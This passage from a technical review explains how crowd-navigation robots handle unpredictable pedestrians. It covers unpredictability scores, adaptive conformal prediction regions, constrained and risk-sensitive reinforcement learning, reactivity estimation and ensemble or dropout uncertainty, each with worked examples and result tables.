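Varying the crowd during training may also raise a robot's success rate without making it better at avoiding pedestrians. Malmir and colleagues trained one policy with a fixed crowd of seven and another with a crowd that changed in size. With five pedestrians, the varied-crowd policy succeeded in 93.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 89.3 per cent for the fixed-crowd policy. The improvement came from hitting walls less, in 1.9 per cent of episodes instead of 6.0, and from fewer timeouts. The varied-crowd policy hit people slightly more often, in 4.5 per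 cent of episodes instead of 3.5, but this difference may be chance because the researchers trained the fixed-crowd policy only once.

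## Giving unpredictable pedestrians more room

Even a robot trained among varied simulated pedestrians will eventually meet someone who walks unlike any of them. A sensible precaution is to stay farther away from people who are hard to predict, while still passing close to everyone else. This requires a measure of unpredictability that the robot can compute while driving, and training that teaches it to act on that measure.

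### Scoring how each person walks

In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues built such a measure into SARL. They began by making the training crowd less predictable. Each simulated pedestrian receives a deviation value $\rho$ at the start of an episode and then moves at every step with the velocity

$$\mathbf v=(1-\rho)\,\mathbf v_{\text{ORCA}}+\rho\,\mathbf v_{\text{random}}.$$

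With $\rho=0$ the pedestrian follows ORCA exactly. With $\rho=0.5$ it keeps half of its ORCA velocity and adds a random push in a new direction at each step, which can make it walk into other people. Learning with this noise was difficult, so the researchers introduced it gradually. They raised the maximum $\rho$ by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes, until it reached 0.5 for the last 2,000 of the 12,000 episodes.

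A small separate network then learned to estimate $\rho$ from a person's track, the positions and velocities observed so far. SARL's main network received the true $\rho$ during training and uses the estimate afterwards. Although the small network learned from random jitter, it also gives high scores to people who walk straight through the middle of a crowd without avoiding anyone, because they depart from ORCA too. The score describes the pedestrian and doesn't show whether the robot's own network is in an unfamiliar situation. Developers check for that by measuring how much several networks disagree.

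Finally, the researchers changed the reward. In this version of SARL, the robot lost reward for coming within 0.1 metres of anybody. They replaced that fixed discomfort distance with $\rho+0.2$ metres, so a steady walker gets 0.2 metres of room and a person with a score of 0.5 gets 0.7.

### Which change prevented collisions

Pohland and colleagues tested the planner in 100 random scenes with up to 20 people. Each person followed ORCA, CADRL or a straight line, with randomly chosen settings. Each row of the table adds one change to the planner in the row above.

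| Planner | Success | Trials with a collision | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 74% | 26% | 153 |
| With noisy pedestrians in training | 85% | 13% | 39 |
| With the score as an extra input | 75% | 20% | 84 |
| With more room for high scorers | 87% | 11% | 28 |

Most of the improvement came from the noisy crowd, even though real people do not jitter at random. Adding the score then more than doubled the number of collisions. Pohland and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to accidental correlations between the score and the movements of noisy ORCA pedestrians.

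One such pattern may come from the velocity formula. A pedestrian with a high $\rho$ advances slowly, because the ORCA part of the velocity shrinks and the random pushes cancel out over time. The network may have learned that pedestrians with high scores stay near one spot and are easy to pass in front of. In the test, however, a high score could belong to someone walking straight ahead at full speed. The new reward would discourage this mistake because it penalises closeness to high scorers however they move, but nobody has tested this explanation.

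The full method had 82 per cent fewer collisions than SARL, but the number of trials with a collision fell by only 58 per cent, from 26 to 11, or about one trial in nine. In trials with a collision, SARL hit people about six times on average, and the full method between two and three times. Noisy training alone had 13 trials with a collision, and the difference between 13 and 11 could easily be chance.

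The score's clearer benefit is efficiency. In the hardest tenth of trials, the full planner took 1.77 times the fastest possible time, compared with 2.11 times for the planner with noisy training alone. The full planner also spent less time in people's personal space, averaging 10.8 per cent compared with 13.5 per cent. From watching the trials, Pohland and colleagues inferred that noisy training had made the robot cautious around everyone, including people who were easy to predict.

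They also tested whether a larger fixed distance would work as well. Standard SARL often ran out of time when they set the distance above 0.1 metres for everyone. But that test used planners without noisy training, so it doesn't show whether noisy training with a slightly larger fixed distance would match the full method.

The researchers then put the planner on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a single forward-facing camera. The robot behaved much like SARL when people crossed its path, passed it or walked ahead of it. When people stood still or stopped suddenly, which ORCA pedestrians in training never did, it classed them as unpredictable and kept farther away than SARL did. The researchers did not test zigzag walking, because image processing was slow and the camera had a narrow view. They note that keeping a distance is of little use in a tight space, where the robot may have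 to slow down instead.

### Sizing a region from past errors

A robot that forecasts where people will be can also measure unpredictability by checking how wrong its forecasts have been. Conformal prediction uses those errors to set a region around the next forecast. Suppose a developer has recorded 19 errors from forecasts made half a second ahead. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among all 20, it has an 18-in-20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error. A circle of that radius around the new forecast will therefore contain the person 90 per cent of the time, however good or bad the forecaster is.

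This argument requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new errors could swap places without changing the odds. Errors recorded among commuters would not be exchangeable with errors among schoolchildren. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this requirement by adjusting the region after every forecast. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, say 0.1, and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method currently aims for. With $\mathrm{err}_t=1$ if the last region missed and 0 if it did not, the update is

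$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Gibbs and Candès used a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, one miss lowers it by 0.0045 to 0.0955, and the next region grows to a size that would have contained 90.45 per cent of recent errors. Each region that contains the outcome raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss, and $\alpha_t$ settles only if about one region in ten misses.

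*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that adjusts the radius directly, in metres. (A different Yao led the 2021 experiment with ORCA and social force crowds.) Each person has a separate radius for each of five future steps, and the radius for two steps ahead starts at 0.2 metres. Suppose a person turns off unexpectedly, so that the two-step forecast is wrong by half a metre each time. With an adjustment step size of 0.1, the radius grows by 9 centimetres whenever the error exceeds it and otherwise shrinks by 1 centimetre.

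| Forecast | Radius | Error | Person inside? | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | No | 0.29 m |
| 2 | 0.29 m | 0.50 m | No | 0.38 m |
| 3 | 0.38 m | 0.50 m | No | 0.47 m |
| 4 | 0.47 m | 0.50 m | No | 0.56 m |
| 5 | 0.56 m | 0.50 m | Yes | 0.55 m |

The simulator makes four forecasts a second, so the circle takes about a second to become large enough. A miss of one centimetre enlarges the circle as much as a miss of one metre. A larger step size would make the circle adjust faster but also fluctuate more.

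Yao's group runs three step sizes at once (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) and favours whichever has recently fitted best, a technique from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their printed formula for judging the fit has its weights reversed. It penalises a circle that is too large nine times as heavily as one that is too small, but a 90 per cent region needs the opposite. The update rule is correct. In simulation, the circles contained the person 90.2 to 92.3 per cent of the time, so any practical effect was small.

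### What the coverage promise leaves out

Gibbs and Candès proved that the miss rate over $T$ forecasts approaches the target whatever happens to the data:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With their step size and a target of 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. A 50-second test episode contains 200 forecasts, which gives a bound of 0.905, so every region could miss without violating it. The bound falls to one percentage point after about 18,100 forecasts, or 75 minutes of watching the same pedestrian. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to the method because a robot in a crowd has no time for a long warm-up.

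Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 tightens the bound to 5 points after 200 forecasts, but two misses in a row then lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to −0.08. When $\alpha_t$ is below zero, the method requires an infinitely large region, which leaves the robot nowhere to go. Developers can prevent this by capping the region, but then the proof no longer applies. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states that the proof requires updating $\alpha_t$ without clipping it.

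The guarantee also applies to an average over time. Suppose a pedestrian spends 90 per cent of the time walking at a distance from the robot and 10 per cent squeezing past it. If the region always contains the person at a distance but never up close, coverage is 90 per cent, even though the region misses the person whenever a collision is possible.

### When the robot's plan changes what people do

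The long-run bound holds even if the robot's own driving causes the forecast errors, because the proof makes no assumption about their cause. Ordinary conformal prediction lacks this protection. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. A car's plan depends on the size of the region around a pedestrian, but the pedestrian's movements depend on the car's plan. Recordings of people who crossed in front of a slow car don't give the right region for a car that accelerates. Even the adaptive method learns only from what the robot actually did, so it can't show how a person would have responded to a different move.

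Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by enlarging the region before each change of plan. For example, errors under the current plan might call for a radius of 1 metre, and the new plan might change the car's acceleration by at most 0.2 metres per second squared. If each unit of change can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 1.5 metres, adding 0.3 metres to the radius keeps the guarantee valid under the new plan. The car then drives the new plan repeatedly, records fresh errors and recalculates.

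This provides a guarantee for every round, but it requires knowing in advance an upper bound on how strongly people can react and a first radius that is safe. The method also assumes that a small change in the car's movement produces a proportionately small change in the pedestrian's. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may switch from waiting to going after a tiny change in the car's speed, and the bound would then have to be very large.

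Huang and colleagues avoid needing such a bound by simulating the reaction. Their robot makes a plan, simulates people responding to it, measures the forecast errors in that simulation, and plans again with the resulting radii. The simulated people follow ORCA, so the radii are right only to the extent that real people react the same way. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly, for groups of agents that react to one another, and leaves tests on physical robots to future work. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), iterative calibration of this general kind can be proven to converge without being proven to provide coverage after each update.

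Coverage is also only one part of safety. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how often a robot comes too close to someone when it checks each plan against adaptive regions before moving. The limit is the sum of the target miss rate, a start-up term that shrinks over time, the share of steps at which the sensors lost a relevant pedestrian, and the share at which the robot found no move that passed the check. If the target is 10 per cent and the last two shares are 2 and 5 per cent, the robot could be too close in up to 17 per cent of steps, even after the start-up term has vanished. The designer can choose the target, but those two shares depend on the sensors and the density of the crowd.

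### Putting a limit on intrusions

A region marks where a person might be, but the robot must still learn during training to stay out of it. One option is to include the uncertainty in the reward, as *Human-aware Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Pedestrian-rich Unstructured Environments* (Golchoubian, 2024) does for vehicles in shared spaces. The designer then has to guess how large the penalty for entering the region should be, and as with the collision penalty, a wrong guess risks making the robot reckless or causing it to freeze.

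Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the tolerated amount instead. The robot receives a cost $C_t$ as well as a reward $R_t$ at each step, and training solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t C_t\Big]\le d.$$

The training algorithm finds the price itself. It keeps a multiplier $\lambda$, which it raises when the average cost per episode $\bar C$ exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers when the cost is below it:

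$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar C-d)\big),\qquad A_t=\frac{A^R_t-\lambda A^C_t}{1+\lambda}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and $A^R_t$ and $A^C_t$ are the advantages of an action for reward and for cost. PPO uses the combined advantage $A_t$ in place of the usual one. For example, suppose an action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1.8. At $\lambda=0.5$ the numerator is 0.1, so training makes the action more likely. If the average cost is 1.4 against a limit of 0.4, a step size of 0.1 raises $\lambda$ to 0.6. The numerator is then −0.08, so training makes the action less likely.

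In Yao and colleagues' planner, the robot is penalised when it comes within 0.25 metres of a person's body or enters the conformal circle around either of the next two forecast positions. The penalty at each step is 2.5 times the depth of the deepest intrusion in metres. A limit of 0.4 per episode allows 16 centimetres of intrusion in total, for example two steps at 8 centimetres each. The planner also receives the circles for all five forecast steps as input.

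The limit applies to the average over training episodes, so a single episode can still include a deep intrusion. The limit also may not hold in a crowd unlike the one in training.

### Results in familiar and altered crowds

Yao and colleagues trained the planner in a 12-metre square among 20 ORCA pedestrians who could not see the robot. They then tested it with three altered crowds. In the first, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the normal maximum. In the second, everyone followed the social force model, and in the third, people walked in tight groups. The table gives collision rates averaged over three training runs, with 1,250 test episodes in each setting.

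| Planner | As in training | Some people rushing | Social force people | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, no circles or limit | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| Circles as input, no limit | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Circles as input and a cost limit | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

Both changes reduced collisions in every crowd. The limit on intrusions accounted for most of the improvement in the training crowd and among rushing people. The circles contributed about as much as the limit among people simulated with the social force model and among groups. Almost every planner did better in the social force crowd than in the training crowd, which suggests that it was easier to cross, so that test provides little evidence about robustness.

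Yao and colleagues did not train a planner with a cost limit and circles of fixed size, so their results don't show how much the conformal sizing matters. A crude forecaster that assumes everyone keeps walking in a straight line at constant speed did about as well as a learned one, with collision rates of 12.8 per cent among rushing people and 5.4 per cent among groups. Either the adaptive circles compensate for poor forecasts, or almost any generous margin is enough.

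The extra safety costs time. In the training crowd, the full planner took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 12.9 for the version without circles or limit. A designer can adjust this trade-off through the limit, as Yao and colleagues showed with one training run for each value:

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 16.2 s |
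| 0.8 | 5.4% | 13.6 s |
| 1.2 | 6.2% | 13.0 s |

In the same study, Yao and colleagues trained their planner once with the robot visible to pedestrians and once with it hidden, then tested each version among pedestrians who gave way and pedestrians who did not. The work on planners trained with a hidden robot lacked this comparison. The version trained with a visible robot collided in 0.9 per cent of episodes when pedestrians gave way and in 49.5 per cent when they did not. For the version trained with a hidden robot, the rates were 0.1 and 2.9 per cent. Among these ORCA pedestrians, hiding the robot during training led to fewer collisions even when pedestrians gave way in the test.

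Finally, the group ran the planner without further training on a small robot with wheels that let it move sideways and a laser scanner that completed only six scans a second. On an outdoor terrace, a person circled the robot, which the forecaster did not predict, and the circles drawn around the forecasts further ahead grew. After the person stopped, the drawn circles shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. The robot also slowed down for a person crossing its path, passed behind them and drove more than 20 metres among pedestrians. Yao and colleagues describe selected runs without counting successes or failures, and they list missed detections of people as a limitation. If the robot fails to detect someone, it draws no circles around them.

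### Limiting the worst episodes

A planner can meet a limit on average cost and still have a few very bad episodes if most of the others are harmless. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a set fraction of episodes, such as the worst fifth. Suppose ten episodes have costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 and 12. The mean is 3. The CVaR for the worst fifth is the mean of 8 and 12, which is 10, and for the worst tenth it is 12. A planner with a cost of 3 in every episode has the same mean, but its CVaR is 3. Both planners would meet a limit of 4 on the mean, but only the second would meet the same limit on CVaR.

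For a cost $C$ and a confidence level $\beta$, the general definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{\mathbb E[\max(C-z,0)]}{1-\beta}\right\}.$$

In the example, the worst fifth corresponds to $\beta=0.8$. Setting $z=8$ leaves an excess of 4 in one episode out of ten, which averages 0.4 per episode, so the CVaR is $8+0.4/0.2=10$. Some researchers name the measure after $\beta$ and others after the worst fraction, so "95% CVaR" and "5% CVaR" can mean the same thing. The figures for the hardest tenth of Pohland and colleagues' trials are CVaR values used to report test results.

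Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR) during training. They average the costs of the worst 5 per cent of recent episodes and raise the multiplier when that average exceeds a limit of 8. A collision has a cost of 3 per step, the maximum. The worst episodes affect only the size of the multiplier, and PPO then weighs the costs of all episodes in the usual way. The multiplier cannot exceed 2, so training may fail to bring the average down to the limit.

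### Circles and ellipses

Li and colleagues also changed the regions from circles to ellipses. Forecasts often predict a person's direction correctly but not their speed, so the errors lie mostly along the path. If the errors reach 0.6 metres along the path and 0.1 metres sideways, a circle that contains them covers 1.1 square metres, while an ellipse with those half-lengths covers 0.19. With the ellipse, the robot can pass beside the person without entering the region.

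To find the shape, the method keeps a running sum for each person and forecast step. For an error $\mathbf e$, a pair of distances in metres, it computes

$$B=I+\sum\mathbf e\mathbf e^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeated errors in one direction stretch $B$ in that direction. The method rescales $B$ so that it determines only the orientation and proportions of the ellipse, and the adaptive conformal update sets the size.

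The identity matrix makes the region start as a circle, and its effect fades slowly. After ten errors of 0.3 metres in the same direction, the ellipse is only about 1.4 times as long as it is wide, and with errors of 0.6 metres it is about 2.1 times as long. The region around a person who has just come into view is therefore nearly circular.

The researchers tested three altered crowds: fast walkers crossing the robot's route from both sides, streams of people merging on the route, and a crowd in which three-quarters of the people sped up during the episode. The planner in the middle column of the table has the same training as the one in the last column but uses circles, so comparing the two shows the effect of shape alone.

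| Altered crowd | Yao's planner | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast crossing | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Merging | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Speeding up | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

Ellipses reduced collisions most in the crossing crowd. When people sped up, nearly all of the improvement came from the new training. That training also uses a different cost formula, so CVaR may not account for all of the improvement. In a crowd like the one in training, the new planner collided in 2.2 per cent of episodes, nearly the same as the 2.7 per cent for Yao's. The ellipses let the robot pass closer to people, and in all four crowds it spent more time in the places they were about to occupy.

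Coverage in the altered crowds fell short of the 90 per cent target. For forecasts one step ahead in the crossing crowd, circles contained the person 76.7 per cent of the time and ellipses 81.4 per cent, although the ellipses averaged 60 per cent less area across the tests. Coverage was lowest about halfway through a typical run, which lasted 17 to 19 seconds in this crowd. Circles covered 88 per cent of people after 2.5 seconds, 52 per cent after 10 seconds and 91 per cent after 20, while ellipses fell to 74 per cent after 10 seconds. Li and colleagues cap the size of the regions and acknowledge that doing so removes the coverage guarantee.

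They ran the planner on the same model of robot as Yao's group, using a laptop with no graphics card. The demonstration showed that the planner can run on cheap hardware, but it did not include a collision count.

### Telling who will give way

A wrong forecast does not always mean danger. If the forecaster predicts that a person will walk straight ahead but they step aside for the robot, the error is large and the region around them grows just as the path clears. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates directly whether each person is responding to the robot.

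They started with Yao's planner, trained among people who ignore the robot, and froze its weights $\theta_0$. They then trained a small correction $\Delta\theta$ among people who give way, which makes the robot more assertive. While driving, the robot uses the weights

$$\theta_t=\theta_0+\kappa_t\,\Delta\theta,\qquad 0\le\kappa_t\le1,$$

so it is cautious when $\kappa_t$ is near 0 and assertive when it is near 1. Another network looks at the last two seconds of movement and estimates the probability that each person is reactive. The scale $\kappa_t$ is a weighted average of these probabilities, with more weight for people who are near and ahead.

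Suppose two people are straight ahead. One is 4 metres away and has a 90 per cent probability of being reactive, while the other is 1 metre away and has a 10 per cent probability. With a range of 5 metres, their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and $\kappa_t=0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$. The robot stays cautious because the nearer person probably won't react to it. With nobody in range, $\kappa_t$ is 1.

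Santjoko and colleagues compared this adaptive planner with three versions of Yao's planner. One was trained among non-reactive people, one among reactive people, and one across all five kinds of test crowd. Each cell gives the collision rate and average path length over 1,250 episodes.

| Test crowd | Trained on non-reactive | Trained on reactive | Trained on all five | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
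| Nobody reacts | 2.8%, 16.5 m | 40.5%, 11.6 m | 7.8%, 15.1 m | 4.5%, 15.8 m |
| Everybody reacts | 0.0%, 16.2 m | 0.8%, 10.7 m | 0.2%, 13.9 m | 0.7%, 11.0 m |
| Half react | 1.4%, 16.6 m | 17.6%, 11.3 m | 3.2%, 14.6 m | 3.9%, 13.6 m |
| The two kinds in separate areas | 2.9%, 15.4 m | 17.1%, 10.8 m | 2.4%, 14.7 m | 5.1%, 13.0 m |
| People switch at random | 1.1%, 16.4 m | 18.2%, 11.6 m | 2.7%, 14.7 m | 5.5%, 14.1 m |

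The adaptive planner takes much shorter paths when people cooperate, but it collides more often than the most cautious planner in every crowd. When half the people react, it saves 2.9 seconds per trip but has one additional collision in about 39 trips. Saving less than two minutes per extra collision is not worthwhile for a delivery robot.

In the table, the robot had fewer collisions when it was trained only among people who ignored it than when it was trained across all five crowds, in every test except the one with separate areas. Training across all five gave it shorter paths, but some of the people in those crowds made room for it, and it apparently learned to rely on this. All the people in these tests used ORCA to avoid one another, so the crowds differed only in how people treated the robot, and the result isn't evidence against mixing different ways of walking.

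Some of the adaptive planner's collisions happen because it misjudges whether people will react to the robot. Its estimator is right 84.8 per cent of the time in simulation. In a crowd where nobody reacts, it wrongly classifies people as reactive 12.6 per cent of the time. This is the dangerous kind of error because the robot then plans as if they will move. On recordings of real pedestrians near a moving robot, the estimator's balanced accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

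In trials on a Jackal robot, Santjoko and colleagues bypassed the estimator and told the robot which pedestrians were reactive. With three virtual pedestrians, the adaptive planner succeeded in all 30 runs, compared with 23 for the planner trained among reactive people. They also demonstrated the adaptive planner with real people whom they instructed either to yield or to keep walking. The estimator has not yet been tested on the robot among real people.

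## Comparing several networks to detect unfamiliar situations

A network trained only in open halls will still output a velocity command in a crowded lift lobby, and the command itself does not show that it may be unreliable. Disagreement among an ensemble of networks can warn the robot that the situation is unfamiliar.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

Several networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on new ones. Plentiful training examples push the networks towards similar outputs. Where there are no examples, nothing corrects the networks, so their outputs depend on the starting weights and the order of the training data.

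Bootstrapping strengthens this effect by giving each network a different sample of the data. The developer draws $n$ examples at random from the full set of $n$, putting each one back before drawing the next. The probability that a given network's sample lacks a situation that occurs $m$ times in the full set is about $e^{-m}$. For a situation that occurs once, this probability is 37 per cent, so there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the five networks never trained on it. For a situation that occurs ten times, the probability is about 1 in 22,000 per network.

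Networks tend to disagree on new inputs, but they don't always. Five networks of the same design, trained in the same simulated crowd, can all make the same mistake in a new situation, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

### Imitating an ensemble with dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets similar variation from a single network. Dropout normally operates only during training, when it switches off random units so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during use and running the network many times on the same input, with different units switched off each time. Training has made the outputs similar for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, where they usually spread out.

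The thinned networks that dropout produces share most of their weights, so their errors tend to coincide. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) gives this as the usual explanation for why ensembles generally do better than dropout. *VOLTA* (2026) also describes ensembles as clearly better on unfamiliar examples. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), however, an ensemble of ten networks understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, while dropout did not, although the test had only five held-out simulations.

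### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Let there be $K$ networks, or $K$ dropout passes through one network. For a given observation, each outputs a bell curve over possible headings, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The usual estimates are

$$u^{\text{ep}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,\qquad u^{\text{al}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more training could reduce. The mean of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise. Their sum is the total variance of a heading drawn from a randomly chosen network.

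The table shows five networks' mean headings in two situations, in radians from straight ahead.

| Situation | Mean headings | Average | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.60, −0.50, 0.10, 0.55, −0.45 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation is 0.8 degrees in situation A and 27 degrees in situation B. If every network's own variance is 0.01, the aleatoric estimate is the same in both situations, and only the epistemic estimate gives a warning.

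### When disagreement means two good options

Suppose that in situation B a person stands two metres straight ahead. Two networks steer well to the left and two well to the right. Any one of them would take the robot about a metre to one side of the person, but their average heading, 0.06 radians, would take it within 12 centimetres of the person's centre. The robot therefore should not average the networks' actions. It can follow one network and use the others only for comparison.

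Networks can also disagree about a situation that all of them have practised thousands of times. Separately trained networks can settle on opposite but equally good sides for passing, as with the conventions that arise in self-play. The formula counts this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, although more training would not remove it.

A single bell curve makes the problem worse because it can't represent passing on the left and passing on the right as separate options. A network that outputs one must either place the curve on one side or spread it over both, with its centre pointing at the person. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) avoids this with a planner that turns random noise into a short sequence of velocities, so the same observation can lead to a pass on either side.

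The pattern of the outputs hints at the kind of disagreement. Tight clusters suggest a choice between options, while headings scattered over the whole range suggest an unfamiliar situation. In situation B, the two left-hand headings differ by only 0.05 radians, as do the two right-hand ones. However, five outputs are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) instead draws a batch of actions from one policy and measures their entropy. If the actions split evenly between two narrow bins, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however far apart the bins are, whereas the variance becomes nine times larger if the distance between them triples. Actions spread evenly over ten bins have an entropy of 2.3.

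The method raises an alarm only if the actions have high entropy and a separate test finds the observation unfamiliar. In five manipulation tasks, one version caught 91 per cent of failures and left 65 per cent of successful runs undisturbed. When either condition was enough for an alarm, it caught every failure but left only 5 per cent of successful runs undisturbed.

Another solution is to have the networks rate the risk of each possible move instead of choosing a move. If both sides are safe, every network should rate both as low risk, and averaging the ratings does no harm.

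### An ensemble of collision predictors

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, did this in an early planner for avoiding pedestrians. They trained five networks to predict whether a given heading would lead to a collision. At each step the robot considers 11 headings, up to 30 degrees to either side, and runs each network 20 times with dropout. From the resulting 100 predictions $P$ for a heading, it computes the cost

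$$C=200\,\mathrm{Var}(P)+25\,\mathbb E(P)+2\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal in seconds, and chooses the heading with the lowest cost.

Suppose a direct heading takes 5 seconds and a detour takes 6, and both have an average predicted collision risk of 0.10. If the variance is 0.03 for the direct heading and 0.002 for the detour, their costs are 18.5 and 14.9, so the robot takes the detour. Without the variance term, the costs would be 12.5 and 14.5, and the robot would go straight. The variance term changes the robot's path gradually, before any emergency switch is necessary. Early in training, Lütjens and colleagues gave the term a large negative weight so that the robot would explore uncertain headings.

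The networks were trained with one simulated pedestrian who followed a reciprocal avoidance rule, then tested with disturbed observations. The variance, summed over the headings, averaged 0.36 in familiar conditions. It rose to 0.82 with sensor noise, 1.37 with the pedestrian's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of observations missing and 2.41 with the position hidden. The planner collided less often than a version without the variance term in all of these tests except the one with missing observations, where the collision rates were similar.

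The method detected sensor faults, but its uncertainty did not rise significantly when the simulated pedestrian stopped cooperating and refused to give way. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have detected this behaviour as new, since cooperative pedestrians also walk straight when they are far away. They also note that dropout can underestimate uncertainty.

### Dropout and ensembles in a learned policy

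In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024, revised 2025), Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues compared the two methods inside a policy that directly chooses the robot's speed and heading. Standard PPO uses the same action variance for every observation, so the mean of the variances would not change with the situation. Flögel and colleagues therefore added an output layer that computes the variance from the observation.

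This made training unstable, because a large variance makes the robot's actions nearly random. The researchers capped the variance and added a penalty that pushes it towards zero, with a weight that grows during training. In a layout with random starting points and goals, policies trained there reached the goal at the following rates:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 80% |
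| With dropout | 90% |
| With variable variance, no penalty | 0% |
| With variable variance and penalty | 60% |
| With variable variance, penalty and dropout | 99% |

Dropout improved the policy even before anyone used it to estimate uncertainty. The penalty, however, makes the aleatoric estimate harder to interpret, because the variance measures how much the policy still randomises its actions, and training drives this randomness towards zero whether or not the sensors are noisy.

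For the uncertainty tests, the researchers trained new policies with just one simulated person, who swapped places with the robot across a circle seven metres in radius. They then compared 20 dropout passes through one network with 20 separately trained networks. The dropout rate was 0.1 in training and 0.5 in the tests. They used four disturbances to create unfamiliar situations: noise in the observations, noise in the robot's movements, people walking at up to eight times their normal speed, and additional people.

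The next table shows how much each unit of disturbance raised the uncertainty about heading, relative to its undisturbed value. With dropout, for example, each additional person raised the estimate of epistemic uncertainty by about twice its undisturbed value.

| Disturbance | Dropout: epistemic | Dropout: aleatoric | Ensemble: epistemic | Ensemble: aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
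| Action noise | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Faster people | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| More people | 1.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Dropout was far more sensitive overall. Flögel and colleagues also conclude that it separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better, but these figures barely support this. Noise should mainly raise the aleatoric estimate, yet with dropout it raised the epistemic estimate about three times as much. The ensemble's figures fit the theory better for heading, but not for speed. The researchers acknowledge that the two estimates rise together, because after such simple training every disturbed scene is partly unfamiliar.

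### Switching to ORCA when uncertainty is high

The robot in this study switches from its learned policy to ORCA, its fallback controller, when

$$u^{\text{ep}}_{\text{heading}}>\lambda_{\text{ep}}\quad\text{or}\quad u^{\text{feat}}>\lambda_{\text{f}},$$

provided that the nearest person is also close and getting closer. The quantity $u^{\text{feat}}$ measures variation in the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from the observation before choosing an action. For extra caution, ORCA treats each person as 1.5 times their actual radius.

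The paper's formulas for the other two conditions appear to contain errors. The formula for "getting closer" is true when the distance has grown. The formula for "close" requires the distance plus half the relative speed to be below 0.9, so a person approaching at 1 metre per second would have to come within 0.4 metres to count as close, and at 2 metres per second the condition could never hold. The software may have used correct versions.

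The table gives the share of collisions that the switch prevented, compared with the same robot without it.

| Disturbance | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 79% |
| Action noise | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

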